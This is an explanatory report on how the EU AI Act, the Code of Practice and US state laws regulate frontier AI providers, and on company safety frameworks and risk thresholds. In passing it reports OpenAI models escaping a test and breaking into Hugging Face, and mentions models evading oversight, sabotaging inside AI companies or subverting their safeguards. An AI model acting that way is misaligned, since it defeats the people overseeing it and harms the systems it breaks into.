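# Risk-Management Policies, Accountability and Post-Market Monitoring for Frontier AI Providers

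## What frontier AI providers owe, and under which rules

Frontier AI providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and offer them to others, including thousands of firms that build products on them. The European Union has placed legal duties on these providers since August 2025 and California since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. Broadly, a provider must keep a written policy for severe risks, assign responsibility for it, monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and work with the firms that build on the model. The most comprehensive rules are in the EU's 2024 AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice that turns the Act's short provisions into steps.

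### Who is who in the value chain

In an invented example, a developer in San Francisco trains a large language model and sells access to it online. A firm in Lyon fine-tunes the model by training it further on a small collection of clinical notes, so that it handles medical language better. A company in Dublin uses the fine-tuned model to build an app that summarises patient records and suggests diagnoses. A hospital in Vienna buys the app for its doctors.

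Each has a role under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a model's provider as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether paid or free. The San Francisco company is a provider even if it has no office in Europe, because the European Commission says the rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The Dublin company is also a provider, but of an AI system. Because that system contains a model, the Act calls the company a "downstream provider". (The Act's term also covers a company that builds an app on its own model, but here it means only firms that build on someone else's.) The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes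 personal use.

The Lyon firm is the hardest to classify because it modifies a model that it did not create. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes a provider itself only in exceptional cases.

All of them, together with the cloud company that hosts the model and the outside evaluators who test it, make up the AI value chain, a term the Act uses without defining. Duties apply along the chain because different parties know and control different things. The hospital sees what happens to its patients, only the San Francisco company can inspect the original training data, and another party wrote the app.

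"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, and monitoring counts as "post-market" from that date. If the San Francisco company opens access to European customers on 1 March and the hospital first logs in to the app in October, the date for the model is 1 March. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that its provider builds into its own publicly available system also counts as placed on the market. A model used only for internal processes is exempt if no outside product or service depends on those processes and they don't affect people's rights, but this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

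### Systemic risk

The Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

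Suppose the Dublin company mixes up two fields in its database and the app displays the wrong dose. Patients may be seriously harmed, but the definition doesn't cover this risk, because the fault is confined to one app and is unrelated to what the most capable models can do. The definition would cover the risk if the underlying model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, because every app on that model might inherit the ability unless somebody blocked it.

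Nobody can measure a model's systemic risk directly, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate other models, based on criteria that include the number of users and the model's access to tools. A company can estimate training compute before training begins, but it is a rougher guide to what the finished model can do.

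### Recital 114 and the articles behind it

The European Commission's *Recital 114* page says that providers of models with systemic risk should continuously assess and mitigate those risks. It suggests doing so through risk-management policies (such as accountability and governance processes), post-market monitoring, suitable measures throughout the model's lifecycle, and cooperation with relevant actors along the value chain.

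This list appears in a recital, a paragraph of the preamble in which the legislature gives its reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles that follow, but a recital creates no duty of its own, and no authority can fine a company for breaching one. This recital also presents its list as examples, with the words "including for example", so a provider that controlled systemic risk by other means would still be acting consistently with the preamble.

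The binding duties are in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Such a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, its testing and its evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give firms that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
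- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

It must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two items unless the model has systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change Article 53, as the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows.

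Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The first two are set out in RGPD's *Article 55*. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, placing on the market or use. The other two duties are to track and report serious incidents and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Recital 115, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, gives the reasoning for both.

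These articles support the recital's examples unevenly. Article 53 gives cooperation with downstream firms a firm basis, at least for documents. Post-market monitoring has a less direct basis. The Act defines a "post-market monitoring system" only for providers of AI systems, such as the Dublin company, and Article 55 does not use the term. The San Francisco company's duty to monitor follows from its duty to mitigate risks that stem from its model's use, since it can hardly do that without looking at how people use the model. That inference is strong, but it leaves open how often the provider must look, at what, and by what method. Accountability inside the company has the least support, since Article 55 does not mention a board, a responsible officer or an internal check.

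### What the Code of Practice proves

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides that detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

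The recital's examples become definite commitments in that third chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory arm for these models) a report on each model before release, and monitors the model afterwards. The signatory also assigns roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance within the company.

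The Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission insists that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. A company that signs the Code therefore does not break the law merely by ignoring one of its measures. To fine the company, the Commission must find a breach of the Act.

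Signing the Code proves very little by itself. Adhering to it matters more, but the Code's introduction says that even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under Article 53, a provider "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Complying with a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers, while adhering to the Code does not.

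The benefits of signing the Code are mostly practical. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether a signatory keeps to the Code, so the company knows in advance which questions to expect. In the first year, the AI Office also treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine took effect.

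A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. Under Article 55, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. If the San Francisco company had not signed, it would have to show from its own records that its testing, mitigations, incident tracking and security satisfy the article. The Commission's guidelines suggest doing this through a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. So the Code is likely to be the benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

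In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

### From voluntary promises to state law

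Published safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which nobody could enforce. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers ten listed subjects and to comply with it. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty. In the bill's findings, lawmakers acknowledge that the major developers already publish frameworks, but object that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. SB 53 still leaves the content largely to the company, so one worry is that a company can lower its exposure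 to penalties by promising less. The law addresses this only in part, by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out the Act's thresholds and duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes its penalties and the main features of the Illinois law, SB 315.

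| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold | Frontier developers: models above 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers: also more than $500 million in annual revenue | The same two thresholds as California | Frontier developers; thresholds — |
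| Main duties | Documentation; model evaluation; assessment and mitigation of systemic risk; incident reports; cybersecurity | All: transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large: public safety framework; summaries of risk from internal use. Whistleblower protection | All: transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours. Large: public safety framework; registration with the state; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Similar to California's, with independent compliance audits in addition |
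| Dates | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before the first date must comply by 2 August 2027 | In force since January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | — |

A dash means only that the table gives no figure.

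The compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train falls under the EU's presumption but not under California's or New York's law. California counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer can cross the threshold after the first run has ended. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. On that wording, the firms in Lyon and Dublin and the hospital in Vienna would owe nothing under SB 53 even if they moved to California. New York's law is no wider in this respect, since buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a business a developer.

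California imposes duties on smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones. For example, a company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report and report incidents, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

The state laws also cover a narrower range of harms. California defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Suppose a flaw in the San Francisco model leads the Dublin app to miss sepsis in 60 patients at a dozen hospitals over a year. This falls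 outside California's definition because the harm did not occur in a single incident and the model did none of the listed things. In the EU, each resulting death could count as a serious incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the three states share one definition of the incidents developers must report. New York and Illinois therefore do not fill this gap.

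The maximum penalties also differ widely. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU maximum is $300 million. California's is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

US rules are still changing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Days later, he convened an expert group to recommend how the state could strengthen its AI safety laws. Starting in 2027, California's Department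 of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, and their thresholds. Congress could supersede all of this, because SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

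## The safety framework: what a risk-management policy contains

A safety framework is a company's written policy for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from its AI models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. SB 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework", and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) uses "Safety and Security Framework". Under the Code, the framework's purpose is to outline the processes and measures that keep a model's systemic risks acceptable.

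A safety framework sets rules for the company that writes it, while a usage policy sets rules for customers. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* describes changes to Anthropic's usage policy that take effect in November 2026. The updated policy bars customers from subjecting the company's models to sustained and needless cruelty, and it requires that a human have the authority to change the model's recommendations in high-risk health, legal and financial uses.

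A system card describes a single model, its test results and its safeguards, normally at launch. A Model Report contains much of the same information, but the company sends it to the AI Office and must use it to justify releasing the model.

The San Francisco company from the earlier example promises in its framework to filter dangerous biology questions on any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Its usage policy forbids the Dublin firm from asking such questions. The company publishes how often the filter failed in testing in its system card, and explains to the AI Office in its Model Report why it accepted the remaining risk. Only the framework exists before the model does, so only it lets an outsider compare what the company did with what it had said it would do.

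### What the Code requires

Under Commitment 1 of the Code, a signatory creates a framework, implements it, keeps it up to date and gives the AI Office access to it. The framework must be "state-of-the-art" and describe, at a high level, how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. Measure 1.1 lists specific contents.

- **Trigger points for evaluation.** Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests, which can be automated. It must say when and why. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or in what tools it has.
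- **Risk tiers and safeguards.** The company states its criteria for acceptable risk, including its tiers, and outlines the safeguards that each tier would call for.
- **Forecasts.** For every risk that has tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. It may give a range or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made with other providers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties.
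- **Outside influence.** The company says whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to go ahead with a model, and by what process.
- **Responsibilities and updates.** The company says who is responsible for managing systemic risk, and how it revises the framework and confirms a new version.

The forecasts are the most unusual item. Some safeguards take a long time to put in place, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft by a state. A company that expects to reach the next tier in nine months has to start on them now, and an AI Office that knows the expected date can ask whether the company has started.

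The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the AI Act's criterion for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. If the San Francisco company notifies the Commission on 20 January 2027 and plans to open access on 1 March, it must confirm the framework by 15 February, two weeks before release, because that date comes before the four-week deadline of 17 February. If it confirms on 15 February, a Monday, it has until the following Monday to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, because Measure 1.4 allows five business days. The five-day limit also applies to every later update.

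After release, the company must assess its framework at least every 12 months, so by 1 March 2028 in this example. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or is no longer being followed. Measure 1.3 gives examples of such grounds: a new way of developing models, a safeguard that has lost much of its effect, or a serious incident or near miss. The incident can involve another company's model if the model is similar, so a break-in by one provider's agents can oblige its competitors to reassess their frameworks.

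The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company asks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists every departure from the framework since the last assessment, gives the reasons, and plans how to address any risk of further departures. A company could adhere fully to its framework and still fail on adequacy if the tests it requires no longer suit the company's newest model.

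Anthropic published something close to an adherence review in October 2024, before the Code existed. Its policy's update page still lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to show a safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the effect on safety minimal. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one had produced rushed work. That may well be right, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the extension or to its judgment that the lapses had little effect. Measure 1.3 would still leave the assessment to the company, though the AI Office would receive the revised framework and a changelog explaining how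 and why it had changed.

### What California requires in public

The ten subjects that large developers must cover in their published frameworks under SB 53 are:

1. the standards and best practices they follow;
2. thresholds for catastrophic capabilities;
3. mitigations;
4. the review of both before deployment or extensive internal use;
5. assessments by third parties;
6. updates to the framework;
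7. the security of unreleased model weights;
8. the response to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance;
10. catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that evades oversight.

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks |
| Thresholds | Tiers, with reasons and the safeguards for each | Thresholds, which may have tiers, and mitigations |
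| Forecast of the next tier | Required | Not required |
| Reader of the full text | AI Office, without redactions | The public, with redactions for such things as trade secrets and security |
| Review | At least every 12 months; adequacy and adherence | At least once a year; update as appropriate |
| Changes | Changelog with reasons; AI Office sees the new version within five business days | New version and justification public within 30 days of a material change |

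So California requires more disclosure to the public, while the EU gives its regulator more information. How well California's penalty for breaching a framework deters companies depends on the framework's wording. If a company has promised to delay a release until a filter passes a stated test, a court can tell whether it broke that promise, but if it has written only that it "may consider" a delay, it is hard to see what would count as a breach.

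### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy's third generation began in February with a complete rewrite, when Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell short. The core of the policy is a table that lists, for each of four capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to carrying out the industry recommendations on its own.

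The first threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its current ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls. It recommends a less specific standard for the industry, a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The second threshold is a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage, especially inside AI companies.

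The fourth threshold, automated research and development, is the most elaborate. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the doubling looks likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the normal combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and the gain at the doubled rate is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

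Anthropic concedes that its threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". It introduced the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, restated it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. The July version excludes a case raised in discussion, in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI tools.

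The difficulty soon had practical consequences. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, after seeing extensive non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Five days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in a filing with the US securities regulator that the threshold had been met. The company said that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold,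 though it called the judgement uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The system card is about one model, the filing is about the direction of the company's research, and the policy's words "observe or expect" allow for both.

Two companion publications contain much of the detail. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets itself public goals, which it calls targets rather than hard commitments. In February 2026, for instance, it set a January 2027 target for building an in-house method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers that would match all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October by the company's own assessment, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September.

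The other publication is the Risk Report, which appears every three to six months and covers all publicly deployed models together, along with some internal ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section near the start on policy changes since the previous report, which helps readers see whether the company still measures itself against the same rules.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the changes. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

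### OpenAI's two frameworks, and Google DeepMind's

OpenAI has one framework for its own purposes and another for regulators. The older one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has been in its second version since April 2025. Its "Tracked Categories" are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, so this version may soon be replaced.

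In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it keeps under the Code. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. The framework divides each of the first three risks into three tiers. For biological and chemical threats, a Tier 1 model offers little beyond a search engine or gives minor help to experts. Compared with the tools available in 2021, a Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human.

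Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. The document also contains no forecast of when any model will reach the next tier, but it is only a summary, so the AI Office may have forecasts that the public does not.

Several executives and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to this framework, and the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", which is weaker wording than Anthropic's requirement of board approval. OpenAI publishes a changelog with its reasons within 30 days and assesses the framework at least every 12 months.

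The split between voluntary and legal policies matters for enforcement. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, and its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense rather than the statutory one. If California's penalty applies only to the document a company designates as its SB 53 framework, the company can keep its more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy, where breaking them would harm only its reputation. No court has yet decided whether the penalty is limited in this way.

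Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The third version, published in September 2025, extended these levels to harmful manipulation.

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample text, based mainly on the Code, with placeholders that companies starting from scratch can fill in. METR warns that the sample may not fully satisfy the Code.

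### How the frameworks score

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggestion for improvement, so a company can see exactly which judgements it disagrees with.

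Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion would reach 54%, the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

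Governance is the area where companies could score highest and where they fall furthest short of the achievable score. Companies can borrow committees, audits and reporting lines from other industries. Some had done so, but most had written little of this down. The median score was zero on the criterion for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and only G42, Cohere and Microsoft also scored above zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

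Copying the best competitor would help companies least in risk analysis, where the best scores are lowest. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state the most risk they would accept, as a probability and a severity, and to pair measurable danger signs with measurable safeguards. For example, if a model raised novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by a stated amount, its filters would have to block a stated share of attempts. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research directions instead of the safeguards Stelling and colleagues were looking for.

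The percentages depend on criteria that another team would have chosen and weighted differently. Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, also led the proposal that served as the benchmark. Anthropic's 34% measures how well its framework meets those criteria, not how much of its risk it controls. The study says that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because it measures companies against commitments that their competitors have already made. If the AI Office read "state-of-the-art" in the Code as the best existing practice on every point, none of the twelve frameworks would have passed.

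A more basic objection is that the study grades documents rather than conduct. A company might run excellent tests under a vague policy, or ignore a precise one. Stelling and colleagues list this as their first limitation, and add that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They grade documents anyway because legislators now treat frameworks as a means of holding companies to account, and outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written. They conclude that current frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a means of accountability. Their reason for grading documents seems fair, but it justifies reading a low score only as "hard to hold to account", not as "unsafe". Checking conduct is harder. METR's review of Anthropic involved private data, the company's cooperation and months of delay, and the doubt in that case concerned the highest-scoring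 of the twelve companies.

The paper also compares successive versions and finds that some commitments became weaker or less specific without a clear justification. It argues that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from backsliding without a changelog that gives reasons.

Some of the scores are already out of date. When the study appeared in December 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force, but Anthropic has since replaced it. On the same criteria, the new policy would probably lose points for specifying fewer safeguards in advance, since Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. It would probably gain some for regular Risk Reports and provisions for external review. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework did not exist when the study appeared. For an assessment of conduct as well as documents, the study refers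 readers to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six domains but covers the frameworks themselves in less detail.

### Should companies write their own rules?

The first argument for letting providers do this is that their staff have worked with the unreleased model and know which tests are no longer informative. In 2024, Anthropic gave this as its reason for no longer specifying its evaluations in its policy, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

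The other advantage of company frameworks is that they can be revised quickly. After version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appeared on 24 February 2026, readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar. Anthropic corrected the text on 2 April. By contrast, the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act. Company frameworks have also given legislators something to copy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules.

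But a company that can revise a policy quickly can also loosen it quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that insider theft added little to the risks the standard was meant to address, because many people could misuse a model only if they found a way around its safeguards. The argument may be sound, but the timing is what a critic would expect if Anthropic could not meet the original standard.

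In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity after the February rewrite, Holden Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He grants that people could easily have got a different impression. If he is right, Anthropic was honest about its policy, but the earlier versions were never as binding as many readers thought, which does little to show that frameworks are a reliable safeguard.

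OpenAI also narrowed its policy, dropping persuasion as a category in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework and saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, arguing that OpenAI is still responsible for doing its part even if persuasion calls for a response from society as a whole. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the new version as clearer overall but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards would work.

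A year later, OpenAI added harmful manipulation, which it had earlier removed, back to the risks covered in the Frontier Governance Framework. It did so because the Code requires every signatory, including OpenAI, to address four risks, and harmful manipulation is one of them. The Code had less effect on the substance, since OpenAI still has no tiers for this risk.

Competition makes companies more likely to loosen their standards. According to Stelling and colleagues, several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors', so if one lowers its standards, the others can do the same without breaking their commitments. Anthropic similarly argues that a developer that pauses alone may let those with the weakest protections set the pace. It concludes in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers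 must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

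## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The tests and tiers in a safety framework exist to help a company decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough to go ahead with a model. Four terms recur in discussions of this decision, and people often confuse them.

Risk tolerance is the greatest risk that someone is prepared to accept, ideally stated as the probability of a given harm over a given time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration sets it for US aviation at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. An acceptance criterion is the rule a company uses to decide whether a particular model passes. A risk tier is a measurable level of capability or risk at which stated safeguards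 become necessary. A safety margin is the allowance the company adds for error and change before it compares the model with the tier.

For the San Francisco company from the earlier example, the four might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | At most a 1% chance per year that the model helps someone cause an outbreak that kills more than 100 people |
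| Acceptance criterion | Release only if the model is below the tier with the margin included, or if the tier's safeguards are in place and work |
| Risk tier | The model solves 50% of the tasks in an evaluation of work with pathogens |
| Safety margin | 14 percentage points on top of the measured score |

Unlike a capability threshold, a risk tolerance describes harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier AI companies mostly set capability thresholds and use them as a proxy for risk. The UK nuclear industry, by contrast, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Capability thresholds leave out conditions outside the model, such as how many groups want to build a weapon and what other tools they have, so the same capability score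 can represent a larger risk next year. They also make it harder to explain why a capability tier calls for one safeguard rather than another.

### What Commitment 4 requires

Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a signatory to define tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, but the company may add other measures, such as the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) or estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. Otherwise the company would have no stated point at which it had to do more.

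A company may use another criterion if tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks that every signatory must assess. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation (CSET, 2025). OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this rule unless the full version that the AI Office receives includes them.

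The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. On this wording, one unacceptable risk is enough to stop a model, and a model that passes on each risk could still fail on the overall risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that existing frameworks mostly leave out how to calculate the overall risk, and there is no agreed way to combine risks as different as a cyberattack and a manipulated election.

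The safety margin must take account of three sources of uncertainty:

- **The source of the risk may change.** A model can become more capable after the assessment, for example through better tools.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** Testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do, which specialists call under-elicitation. The company must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
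- **The safeguards may fail.** Someone may get around them or switch them off, or the model itself may subvert them.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or will foreseeably soon stop being so, the company must hold the model back, restrict access, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the start before going any further. Withdrawal and recall do little once anyone can download a model's weights, so the decision to release an open model is close to final.

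### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The San Francisco company's tier for biological risk starts at a score of 50% on its evaluation, and its new model scores 38%. With earlier models, outsiders later got scores about 8 points higher on the same evaluation than the company's own testers had. The company also expects updates and better tools to add 6 points before its next assessment.

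38 + 8 + 6 = 52

The total crosses the tier's threshold, so the company must treat the model as having reached that tier, even though no test score has exceeded 38%. The company can still release the model if it has the safeguards for that tier in place.

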